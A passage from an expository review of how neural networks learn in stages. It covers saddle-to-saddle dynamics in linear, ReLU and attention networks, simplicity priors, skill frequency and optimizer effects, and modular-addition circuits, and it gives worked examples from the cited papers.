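A linear network with a single weight matrix doesn't learn one component at a time. Every component approaches its target strength $s$ as $s(1-e^{-t})$, so all of them are half learned at about $t=0.7$, whatever their strength. This network can compute exactly the same functions as the two-layer linear network, so the steps must come from multiplying small weights together, not from the complexity of the function or any nonlinearity in the neurons. With three weights in each chain instead of two, each weight initially grows at a rate proportional to its square, and the times at which the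 two components in the example are half learned rise from 2.5 and 6.9 to roughly 330 and 1,000.

The network can't get permanently stuck, since the loss has saddle points but no local minimum worse than the best solution. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are components, the network learns only the strongest components, as many as it has hidden neurons.

The formula assumes that the components start in separate directions, but with random weights they don't. Components that share a direction push each other apart, which delays learning. Even so, when Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks from small random weights, the learning curves stayed close to the formula. The curves for a network with tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, also stayed close, although the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

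### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children tend to distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) used the linear solution to explain why a network might do the same. In its smallest example, the network receives one of four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and has to output that item's properties.

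Suppose there are seven properties. All four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item also has a property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The correlation matrix, summed over the items, then has four components:

| Component | Strength | Half-way time from $p_0=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | $\sqrt7\approx2.6$ | 2.8 |
| Animals against plants | $\sqrt3\approx1.7$ | 4.1 |
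| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9 |

The network first treats all the items alike, then separates animals from plants, and finally learns the individual items. The animal-plant component is stronger than the two below it because it accounts for more of the table.

The same arithmetic predicts a temporary mistake, which is a much more specific prediction than a loss curve with steps. One item in four can fly, so after the first component the network's output for flying is 0.25 for every item. The second component adds another 0.25 for both animals, because the only item that flies is an animal. The flying output for the salmon climbs to almost 0.5, and it returns to zero only when the network learns to separate the canary from the salmon. The error on this one fact rises while the total error falls. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's false beliefs,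 such as the belief that worms have bones, and they prove that a linear network with one weight matrix never makes such mistakes.

Besides using hand-picked tables, Saxe and colleagues generated properties by a process that resembles evolution. The items sit at the tips of a tree. Each property's value starts at the root and passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping at each one. They calculated that the components of such data follow the branches of the tree, and that the components for broader splits have larger singular values.

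In this theory, a network learns broad distinctions first only because their components are usually stronger. The researchers also describe data in which middle-level categories, such as birds and fish, differ unusually strongly from each other. The middle-level components are then the strongest, so the network should learn them first. Such data would distinguish the linear theory from the looser claim that networks learn general distinctions before specific ones.

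Noise can also hide a component completely. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of $K_o$ objects that tend to share $K_f$ features, in a dataset of $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ features. Each shared feature occurs with probability $p$ inside the category, and features occur with a lower probability $q$ elsewhere. The network picks out the category only if

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1.$$

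If the first factor is 1, a category of 40 objects and 40 features is large enough to stand out among 1,000 objects and 1,600 features.

A transformer can follow the linear theory quite closely on data of this kind. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge*, Jones and McClelland (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 92 sentences such as "robin can fly". The sentences combined eight living things with four relations, and the model had to predict the last word. It first learned which words tend to follow each relation, regardless of the living thing. Then it learned the components that depend on the living thing, stronger ones first. It learned to separate plants from animals, then trees from flowers, then pine from oak. The pine was the only plant without leaves, and the model's prediction that a pine has leaves rose before it fell.

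This was a hard test of the linear theory because the model had nonlinear parts, more weight matrices than the theory covers and a different loss. But its query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, hardly changed, and its feedforward layer played no role. Attention stayed evenly split between the two input words, so the information about the item travelled along a nearly linear path. The experiment supports the theory for what the model learned about the items, but does not show how a model learns where to attend.

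### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The linear solution doesn't explain why networks with other kinds of units produce similar curves. Zhang and colleagues give a more general account, which starts with the effect of adding a unit to a fully trained network.

When a network with one unit has trained until it can't improve, its gradient is zero. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero doesn't change the function the network computes, assuming a type of unit that outputs nothing in that state. The old unit's gradient therefore stays at zero. The gradient for the new unit's outgoing weights is proportional to its output, and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights. The output and the outgoing weights are both zero, so the new unit's gradient is zero too. The best solution of the narrow network is therefore a stationary point of the wide one.

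Copying the old unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies has the same result. Under mild conditions these stationary points are saddles, since changing the extra unit's weights in the right direction would lower the loss. Repeating the construction gives a nested series of saddles in the same wide network, corresponding to the best one-unit solutions, the best two-unit solutions and so on.

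Training paths connect the saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. A unit with zero weights stays at zero. The weight settings that satisfy such a condition form an invariant manifold, a region that gradient descent with very small steps never leaves. Inside this region, the network behaves like a narrower one. If the weights are at a saddle with one effective unit and a small nudge breaks exactly one of these conditions, the network moves through the region with two effective units until it reaches a stationary point there. If two units aren't enough to fit the data, that point is usually the next saddle.

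What counts as a unit, and therefore as a simple solution, depends on the architecture:

| Network | Unit | What each new unit can add |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Neuron | One more component, so the rank of the learned matrix goes up by one |
| ReLU | Neuron that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise | One more kink, where the output changes slope |
| Convolutional | Kernel, a small filter that the network applies at every position | One more kernel |
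| Attention | Attention head | One more head |

The same function can be simple for one architecture and complex for another. A parabola takes one neuron if the neurons square their inputs, but a ReLU network needs many kinks to approximate it. To predict which of two solutions a network reaches first, one therefore has to count the units each solution needs in that network's architecture.

This only shows that a path from saddle to saddle exists. Random starting weights never lie exactly on an invariant manifold, so for training to follow such a path, something has to bring the weights close to one.

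### Two causes of waiting

In linear networks, every neuron's weights grow fastest along the strongest component of the data, so after a while all the neurons point in nearly the same direction. A network with a hundred neurons then acts like a network with one. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the weights start at a small size $\epsilon$, then when the weights along the strongest component reach a size of about 1, the rest are only about $\epsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two largest strengths. For strengths of 3 and 1 and $\epsilon=0.001$, that is about 0.01. This result also fills a gap in the older solution, which assumed that the weights were aligned from the start.

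In linear attention, small differences in the starting weights determine which head grows first. A head multiplies its key weights by its query weights, so its growth rate rises more than proportionally with its size. The simplest equation of this type is $dv/dt=v^2$, with the solution $v(t)=1/(1/v_0-t)$. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at $t=99$, when the second is still only about 0.04. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have been at 0.8 when the first reached 1. A small random advantage thus becomes a large one, and a single head grows while the others stay close to zero.

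The two causes affect the weights differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, differences in the data lead to low-rank weights, where many units share a few directions, while differences at initialization lead to sparse weights, where a few units are large and the rest are near zero. An experimenter can therefore tell which cause is at work by examining the weights during a plateau, even when the loss curves look the same.

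For other activation functions, Zhang and colleagues look at how a neuron responds when its weights are close to zero. If the response is roughly proportional to the weights, as with tanh, they expect early growth to follow the strongest direction in the data. If the response is roughly quadratic, they expect one neuron to grow faster than the others.

### Changing the width, the data and the starting weights

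The two causes imply different effects of width. Adding neurons to a linear network should have little effect once it has enough to learn every component, because the timing depends on the data. Adding heads to linear attention should shorten the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in simulations.

Bringing the data's singular values closer together shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network. Exactly equal values merge the steps only in linear networks, leaving just the first plateau, near zero weights.

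The plateaus gradually got shorter as the random starting weights got larger, because training passed farther from the saddles. With starting weights of intermediate size, the plateaus were hard to see, but the network still learned simpler solutions before more complex ones.

The most informative test started from large, low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. These weights are far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell quickly at first, without an initial plateau, and then went through the usual plateaus and drops, so stepwise learning doesn't require starting near a saddle. When the starting weights had exactly the rank that the task required, the loss fell in a single smooth exponential curve. People often read such a curve as a sign of lazy training, but here the network had learned low-rank weights, so the curve's shape alone can't rule out feature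 learning.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on real data, to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, with starting weights of about one millionth. Each network had a thousand hidden neurons, but the rank of its first layer never rose much above two, and each drop in the loss came as another singular value of that layer grew. The strength that was predicted to govern the second plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, and 1.38 for the digits 3 and 5, which are harder to tell apart. As predicted, the second plateau was longer for 3 and 5. The strengths matched the durations only approximately, as expected for images, because their pixels are strongly correlated.

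During a plateau, a network may be using only some of its input. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier result that linear networks given two kinds of input can first settle near a saddle where they use only the kind that is faster to learn. If training stopped there, the network would ignore the other kind, and the flat loss would give little sign that further training would change this.

### Where the account fails

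For tanh networks, the theory predicts training only up to the first drop. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so the neurons line up along one direction as they would in a linear network. But a group of tanh neurons whose weights point in the same direction and differ in size doesn't act like a single tanh neuron, and training doesn't preserve the arrangement. The weights are therefore not on an invariant manifold that would guide them to the next saddle. This doesn't contradict the close match in the 2013 experiments, but it suggests that the match won't carry over to every task.

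Large random weights almost never lie near an invariant manifold, so networks that start with them generally don't move from saddle to saddle. Steps also disappear when one unit can learn the whole task. For example, a linear network with a single output has only one component to learn, however many inputs it has, so it passes only one saddle during training.

The theorems about saddles and invariant manifolds cover deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between the saddles covers only two-layer networks. Much of that analysis is a heuristic argument supported by simulations. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier proofs had covered the entire training path only in special cases, such as diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. For ordinary linear networks with random starting weights, researchers understood the first saddle well but not the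 later ones.

In deep networks, it isn't clear which layer should gain a unit at each step. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer networks with and without skip connections, which let information bypass a layer and are standard in transformers. The networks that could bypass more layers learned faster. The weights in the bypassed layers can stay near zero while the other layers learn, so the network behaves like a shallower one. A deep network might therefore grow more complex by bringing whole layers into use, as well as by adding units within them.

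### Noise in the gradients

The theory describes smooth movement along the average gradient. In practice, people estimate the gradient from small random batches, which adds noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) works out how this noise affects each component. In its experiments, deep linear networks still learned the components in order of strength, but took longer to learn each one.

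In a two-weight chain with clean labels, the noise in one weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight multiplied by the remaining error. The noise is small at first because the weights are small, peaks when the product of the two weights reaches a third of its target, and vanishes at the end because the error does. Corlouer and colleagues prove more generally that the noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it. Someone who monitors gradient noise could therefore see a component forming before it is complete.

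The derivation assumes that the weights are aligned with the components and balanced between layers, but experiments without these assumptions gave qualitatively similar results. Noise may matter more in other models. The same paper cites a finding that noise pushes diagonal linear networks toward sparser solutions than smooth gradient descent would reach.

### A proof for ReLU networks

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, May 2026) proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns one neuron at a time throughout training. The proof applies when the training inputs are all at right angles to one another, in the limit as the starting weights shrink toward zero.

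The proof turns training into a race. Each neuron starts out responding to a random subset of the training examples, and it grows exponentially at a rate that depends on the labels of those examples:

$$r_j=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i\in A_j}y_i^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $A_j$ is the set of examples that neuron $j$ responds to, whose labels have the right sign for it, and that the network hasn't fitted yet. The first neuron to reach a noticeable size jumps to its final value and fits all its examples. Those examples then drop out of the other neurons' sums, so the neurons that shared them grow more slowly.

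For example, suppose one neuron grows at a rate of 0.5 and another at 0.4, with time scaled so that a neuron jumps when its rate multiplied by time, added up over training, reaches 1. The first neuron jumps at $t=2$. The second would jump at $t=2.5$ if its rate stayed the same, but if the first has just fitted examples that make up half of the second's sum, the second's rate falls to 0.28 and it jumps at about $t=2.7$. Learning one component can therefore delay another, which never happens in the linear network with separate components. The order of learning depends on the data and the random start together.

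Town and colleagues turned this race into an algorithm that computes the jump times without training a network. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the algorithm predicted. This is strong evidence, because the prediction could easily have been wrong. However, the algorithm relies on an assumption about the data that real datasets don't satisfy exactly.

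The proof also shows that, in the moderately wide networks it covers, learning one neuron at a time leads to a solution close to the simplest, as measured by the sum of the squared weights. The final sum is within a constant factor of the smallest sum with which the network could fit the data. Earlier work had shown that such networks usually don't reach the minimum itself.

### Deeper networks

Depth has a large effect on the length of the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with smooth activations, including tanh, in which the first $r$ layers start with small weights of size $\epsilon$ and the others start at ordinary size. Up to constants, the time to leave the first saddle is

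$$T\approx\frac1\Gamma\times\begin{cases}1 & r=1\\ \ln(1/\epsilon) & r=2\\ \epsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge3\end{cases}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the size of the average of the label multiplied by the input. For $\epsilon=0.001$, the last factor is about 7 with two small layers, 1,000 with three and a million with four. The total number of layers affects only the constants. The formula requires $\Gamma$ to be above zero, so it doesn't cover parities, for which the leap is the relevant measure.

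Rawal and DeWeese also found that a target with several features doesn't produce several steps when the network has a single output. All the features start to grow together, in proportions that the data fix in advance, and the network leaves the first saddle only once. An experimenter who built five features into the data and saw one drop in the loss would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned only one of them.

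Deep ReLU networks need a different notion of simplicity. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses the fastest way out of the saddle at zero. Along that route, the weight matrices in later layers are close to rank one, but those in the first few layers can have a higher rank. The paper constructs a small dataset for which the first layer has rank two. It also proves that the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ is at least about $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other. This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths, because the factor is only 2 in layer 16.

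Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that bottleneck rank increases from one saddle to the next. This rank is the smallest number of values that a middle layer could pass on without changing the function the network computes. If so, a step in a deep ReLU network would widen the bottleneck by one, and the early layers could already be doing something complicated by then. Other researchers have described a gradual increase in the rank of the weights in transformers.

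Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied the later saddles, where some neurons are inactive, in deep networks for which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. They proved that a network that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the weights of the inactive neurons remain small and settle into a fixed direction. In their experiments, the network then left that saddle and approached another where some neurons were still inactive. They couldn't prove that this move happens, and they describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run in deep networks as an open problem.

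## Separate circuits learned one after another, easiest first

A neuron or a singular component is a small piece of a solution, while a circuit can include many neurons. In 2023, Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery proposed the low-hanging fruit prior, a claim about which circuits training finds. They describe gradient descent as a greedy search that makes whatever change lowers the loss soonest, usually keeps it, and continues from there.

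### Two small circuits or one compact algorithm

Suppose a task has two solutions with the same final loss. One has two circuits, each of which needs ten correct parameters and lowers the loss on its own. The other is a single algorithm that doesn't lower the loss until all 15 of its parameters are correct. A preference for compactness would favor the 15-parameter algorithm over the two circuits, which need 20 parameters in total.

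The compact algorithm is harder to find, though. Suppose a guess gets each parameter right half the time. Finding a small circuit with ten parameters then takes about $2^{10}$, or 1,024, tries. The search can keep the first circuit while it looks for the second, so finding both takes about 2,000 tries. The compact algorithm has 15 parameters, so finding it takes about $2^{15}$, or 33,000, tries. If neither small circuit helped without the other, the search would have to get all 20 parameters right at once, which would take about a million tries.

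The parity experiments of Barak and colleagues showed that gradient descent doesn't guess at random, so these numbers aren't training times. But under the leap conjecture, as with random guessing, the time depends mostly on the largest amount the learner has to find at once, and very little on the total.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. Training can more easily find a circuit that works almost as well at many nearby weight settings than one of the same size that needs precise weights. The local learning coefficient is one measure of this tolerance. Vaintrob and Panickssery had no explicit formula for difficulty. When someone asked for one, Vaintrob loosely suggested a penalty on weights that encourages modular networks. Without a formula, we can use the prior to predict the kind of solution, but not which circuit is learned first or when.

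It differs from two better-known priors. One is the Solomonoff prior, which favours the shortest program that fits the data. People apply it to neural networks because a simple solution leaves many weights free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible weights. Vaintrob and Panickssery object that training follows the local slope, so a large region of good solutions doesn't help much if no downhill path leads there.

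The speed prior favours programs that run quickly or, in some versions, programs with few sequential steps. It often favours the same solutions as the low-hanging fruit prior, since shallow heuristics can run in parallel. The two priors differ when training can build a long computation in stages. Once a few shallow circuits exist, a new circuit can use their outputs, and a later one can use its output in turn. The resulting program may be slow to run even though each circuit was easy to find.

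### Redundant cues and clock arithmetic

If a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, the low-hanging fruit prior predicts that a network will learn at least part of both. Vaintrob and Panickssery tested this on images that combined a handwritten digit with a small pattern. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so a network could classify every image from either one alone. They estimated that each cue had an effective dimension (roughly, the number of parameters that matter) of around 100. The network learned both at comparable rates, and the part that read digits seemed somewhat more stable.

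They then moved the trained weights in a direction that preserved digit reading and disabled pattern reading. They expected the overall loss to stay flat, since the digits were enough. The loss instead rose noticeably, but stayed about ten times lower than the disabled circuit's loss.

A redundant cue can still help a network reduce its loss. Suppose there are two labels, and each cue alone gives the right one a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If the network treats the cues as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds to get 361 to 1. The usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the right label's probability, falls from about 0.051 with one cue to 0.003 with both. So the gradient still pushes the network to learn the second cue after it has learned the first.

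This is decent evidence that learning one sufficient cue doesn't stop a network from learning another. But the experiment made the two cues about equally difficult, so it doesn't provide evidence that networks learn the easiest circuit first.

Their other experiment used modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $9+5=2$. Small networks often learn to do this with waves. For a frequency $k$, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ a score of

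$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\Big),$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct. With $p=23$ and $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.96, so the margin is thin. Adding up the scores for all 11 distinct frequencies gives 11 for the right answer and $-0.5$ for every other. Each frequency needs its own circuit, and each circuit widens the margin, so this looks like an ideal case for the low-hanging fruit prior.

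In a small transformer, the circuits formed in sequence, but pairs or triples often appeared at the same time or nearly so. A purely greedy account doesn't easily explain this. If the network found each circuit by a separate search, the discoveries should come at unrelated random times. Close pairs should then be unusual, because the chance of the next circuit arriving within a twentieth of the average gap would be only about 5%. Vaintrob and Panickssery hadn't done a proper statistical analysis, so the pattern might be weaker than it looked. If the pattern is real, either finding one circuit helps the network find another, or several circuits grow in parallel before any of them is visible.

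### Frequency as a measure of ease

To predict an order, a theory needs a measure of how easy each skill is to learn. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used how often the skill is useful. They wanted to explain why the average loss of neural networks falls along a smooth power law as they grow or train longer, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly.

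Their model makes three assumptions. Knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. And the frequencies with which the quanta are needed follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most common has frequency $p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If every missing quantum adds the same amount of loss to the examples that need it, then after a network has learned the first $n$, the loss above its final value is

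$$L_n-L_\infty\;\propto\;\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\;\approx\;\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Each new quantum lowers the loss abruptly on a few examples, and the sum of many such drops is a smooth curve.

The model predicts timing only if we also assume that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. The two-weight chains nearly fit this assumption, since a chain of strength $s$ takes roughly $1/s$ time to learn. Under this assumption, the number of quanta learned in $S$ steps is proportional to $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the remaining loss to $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

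Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity to check that this could happen in a real network. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. One control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 tasks. Each task is to compute the parity of its own set of three task bits. Parity has no easy first step, so the network should learn each task all at once. The tasks are about equally hard, so they differ mainly in frequency. With $\alpha=0.4$, the tenth task is 25 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times rarer. By the formula, training ten times longer should multiply the number of learned tasks by about five and halve the remaining loss.

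The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, and the drops came roughly in order of task frequency, though the average loss across tasks fell smoothly. The results were noisier when they varied the size of the network instead of the amount of training. The researchers suggest that the random starting weights influence which tasks a network learns.

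*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives an exactly solvable version of this setup, in which skills are orthogonal functions that each have their own sharp transition. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured the order in which a network learned 64 two-bit parity tasks. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and when the network learned it was $-0.80$, where $-1$ would mean a perfect order from common to rare. Frequency is therefore a good predictor of the order when difficulty is matched, though the network still learned some tasks before more common ones. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for the median task.

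### The optimizer changes the timetable

If a skill's frequency sets the size of its gradient, a skill that is ten times rarer should take about ten times as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, a network trained on two independent parity tasks with frequencies of 1 and 0.1 took only about twice as long to learn the rare task as the common one. Performance on the rare task began to improve quickly just as the network finished learning the common one, a pattern called the Domino effect.

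The researchers had used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. To see whether Adam could be the cause, they replaced the network with a much simpler model, in which each skill is a direction in weight space and progress on the skill is the distance travelled in that direction. The directions are perpendicular, so under plain gradient descent the skills don't affect each other, and the time to learn the rare skill grows in proportion to its rarity.

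They then tried SignGD, a special case of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of its gradient. Suppose the common skill pushes a weight up with a force of 0.9 and the rare skill pushes it down with a force of 0.1. The total is positive, so the weight moves up exactly as far as it would without the rare skill. This happens for almost every weight until the common skill is nearly learned and its gradient fades. The weights then move at full speed to learn the rare skill.

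A simple equation captures this competition. If $u_i$ is the fraction of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_jp_ju_j+N_0},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $N_0$ stands for effort wasted on noise. Take two skills, one a hundred times as common as the other, and no waste. When the common skill is 99% learned, the rare one is less than 5% learned, but it reaches 99% after only about 1.9 times as long as the common one took. Plain gradient descent would take a hundred times as long.

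With many skills of very unequal frequency, the $n$-th skill is fully learned at a time proportional to $n$, however rare it is. The quantization model predicts the same order but a time proportional to $1/p_n$, where $p_n$ is the skill's frequency. The researchers tested both predictions by training real networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam. For the best-performing settings, the loss fell at a rate between the two predictions. So the quantization model's assumption about timing doesn't hold in general, even where the order is right.

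The Domino effect can also depend on how skills are spread over the weights. In a test with four terms of very different sizes, SignGD reduced all four at the same pace when each term depended on its own weight, but one after another when every term depended on a mixture of the weights. Plain gradient descent behaved identically in both cases. Sequential learning under Adam could therefore come partly from the optimizer, and repeating the run with plain gradient descent is an easy way to check.

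### Skills that depend on other skills

Frequency alone can't explain the order in which skills are learned if some skills are built from others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) extended multitask parity to include such skills. They gave networks four basic tasks, each the parity of a separate set of four bits out of 64, and a composite task, the parity of all 16 of those bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, and about 490 trillion to choose 16.

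When the training data contained all five tasks in equal proportion, networks learned the basic tasks before the composite one. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of these needed fewer than 200 million. When the researchers removed the basic tasks but kept the same number of composite examples in each batch, none of the 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples.

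The skill disappeared along with its supposed prerequisites, which is strong evidence that it depends on them. The result also fits the low-hanging fruit prior well because the larger problem was easier to learn, as with the staircase functions.

The 27 successes came from networks with two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 succeeded, and they took much longer. The basic tasks may help because the first layer can compute the four basic parities and the second can combine them. This can't be the only reason, because networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the basic tasks. The paper calls the task contrived, and points out that people do train useful narrow systems on narrow data, such as those in self-driving cars.

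Circuits that form at different times can overlap within the network. In another experiment, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then deleted neurons that seemed unimportant for one family. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore that family's composite task with a little retraining. Often the network could also recover some of its performance on the other family. How entangled the two families were depended heavily on the random seed. An experimenter who looks for separate groups of neurons may therefore miss skills that the network learned separately.

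Minniti and colleagues combine frequency and dependency in one formula. If a network already has a set $I$ of skills, the time to learn a new skill $q$ is

$$T_q(I)\;\propto\;\frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the fraction of examples that need the skill, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network already has. For example, $x^8$ may be hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square numbers, since it only has to square three times.

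They tested the balance between the two with pairs of tasks. The parent task was a parity, and the child task combined the parent's answer with another parity through a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Networks learned the parents first when the child appeared 1.1 times as often as the parent, but learned most of the children first when it appeared five times as often. The target functions were the same in both cases, so the frequencies alone changed the order of learning. The results come from only three random seeds, but the formula predicts this reversal.

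The NAND gate matters because, unlike a parity, its output can be partly predicted from one input. A network that has learned neither input can learn only that the output is 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Learning one input reduces the average uncertainty to 0.5 bits, because the output is certain when that input is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1. In a related experiment, the loss on one such task paused at almost exactly 0.5 bits after the network had learned one of the two parities, then fell when it learned the other.

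The formula's weak point is $\kappa$, which Minniti and colleagues define by how far the weights have to move and how strongly the gradient pushes them there. If someone estimates $\kappa$ only after seeing which skill came first, the formula can fit any order. For Boolean functions, the leap gives an independent estimate. For a transformer that learned to write numbers as English words, the researchers used a rough substitute, the number of groups of weights involved in learning each skill. Later skills tended to be rarer and to involve more groups, which is consistent with the formula, but this is a much looser test than the parity experiments.

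### Predicting the order of frequencies

Modular addition allows a more exact prediction because the experimenter can choose how strongly each frequency appears in the data. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting the order, timing and size of the drops in loss in two-layer networks with small starting weights.

The method divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are near zero, and active ones, which produce the network's output. Let $r(x)$ be the error that the active neurons leave on input $x$. The utility of a dormant neuron with output $f_i(x)$ is

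$$\mathcal U_i=\mathbb E_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\,r(x)\rangle\big],$$

which measures how well its output matches the missing part of the answer. While a neuron is dormant, its weights turn fairly quickly towards a direction of high utility but grow slowly. The method adds up each neuron's utility over time, and the first to reach a threshold becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they can't reduce the loss any further. This leaves a new error, which changes the utilities of the remaining dormant neurons, and the cycle repeats.

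For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a fixed list of $p$ values, shifted by that many places. A Fourier transform splits the list into waves of different frequencies, and the method uses the strength of each wave to predict which frequency the network will learn next. It also predicts that learning a frequency lowers the loss by the square of its strength divided by $p$, and that the time before the frequency appears is at least proportional to one over the cube of its strength.

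They trained a network of 18 neurons with $p=20$ and three frequencies, for which the formulas give:

| Frequency | Strength | Drop in loss | Minimum time, relative to the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 64 |

The network learned the frequencies in this order. A simulation of the method from the same starting weights closely matched the actual training. The neurons split into groups, one for each frequency.

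This result is stronger than the one for multitask parity because it predicts the size and timing of each step, as well as the order. It rests on some simplifications. In the analysis of modular addition, whole groups of neurons become active together, whereas the general method activates neurons one at a time. Kunin and colleagues proved only for diagonal linear networks that the method matches gradient descent as the starting weights shrink toward zero, and the method doesn't cover deeper networks.

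Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the prediction to other operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. Mathematicians describe such operations with matrices, and the smallest matrices that can't be split further play the role of frequencies. In a two-layer network that combines $k$ operations, a matrix representation of size $n$ and strength $s$ has a maximum utility proportional to

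$$\frac{s^{\,k+1}}{(Cn)^{(k-1)/2}},$$

where $C$ is 1 for representations that are equivalent to their complex conjugates and 2 for others. At equal strength and with the same $C$, a representation by 2-by-2 matrices has about 71% of the utility of a one-dimensional one when $k=2$, but only 25% when $k=5$. Networks should therefore learn small representations first, more clearly so for long sequences. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who had combined only two operations, found it hard to detect such an order.

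### Why circuits might arrive together

The same theory suggests an explanation for the pairs and triples in modular addition. Clear steps require frequencies of different strengths. Most experiments represent each number by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which makes every frequency equally strong, so the data do not determine the order in which the network learns them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this case with $p=23$ and 512 neurons. With small starting weights, every frequency grows in parallel inside each neuron. The one that comes to dominate is usually the one that happened to start large and with its incoming and outgoing waves well aligned. It outgrows the others, as the largest attention head does in linear attention. Different frequencies dominate different neurons, and together the 512 neurons covered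 all 11 frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, that random starting weights spread the neurons evenly over the frequencies.

If something similar happens in a transformer, circuits for several frequencies would be growing from the start, and those with similar luck would become visible at about the same time. The pairs would then result from ties in the data. But the proofs concern two-layer networks without attention, so this is only a plausible guess. It could be tested by giving the transformer frequencies of clearly different strengths. If the pairs separated, ties would be the likely cause, but if they persisted, one circuit would probably be helping another to form.

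Modular addition also complicates the idea that every step lowers the loss. A network trained on only some of the possible sums may memorize them and give correct answers to new sums only much later, a delay known as grokking. In the February 2026 experiments, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the sums and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The network first memorized the sums that appeared in both orders, such as $3+8$ and $8+3$, while its accuracy on the other training examples fell to zero. It then memorized the other examples too.

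By this point the training loss was close to zero, but each neuron still contained a mixture of frequencies. Weight decay removed the weaker ones while the dominant frequency kept growing, and the error on new sums dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main force, and accuracy on new sums slowly approached 100%. A greedy account can include these late changes only if it counts the penalty on large weights as well as the error on the training data.

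## Stages as a trade between fit and complexity

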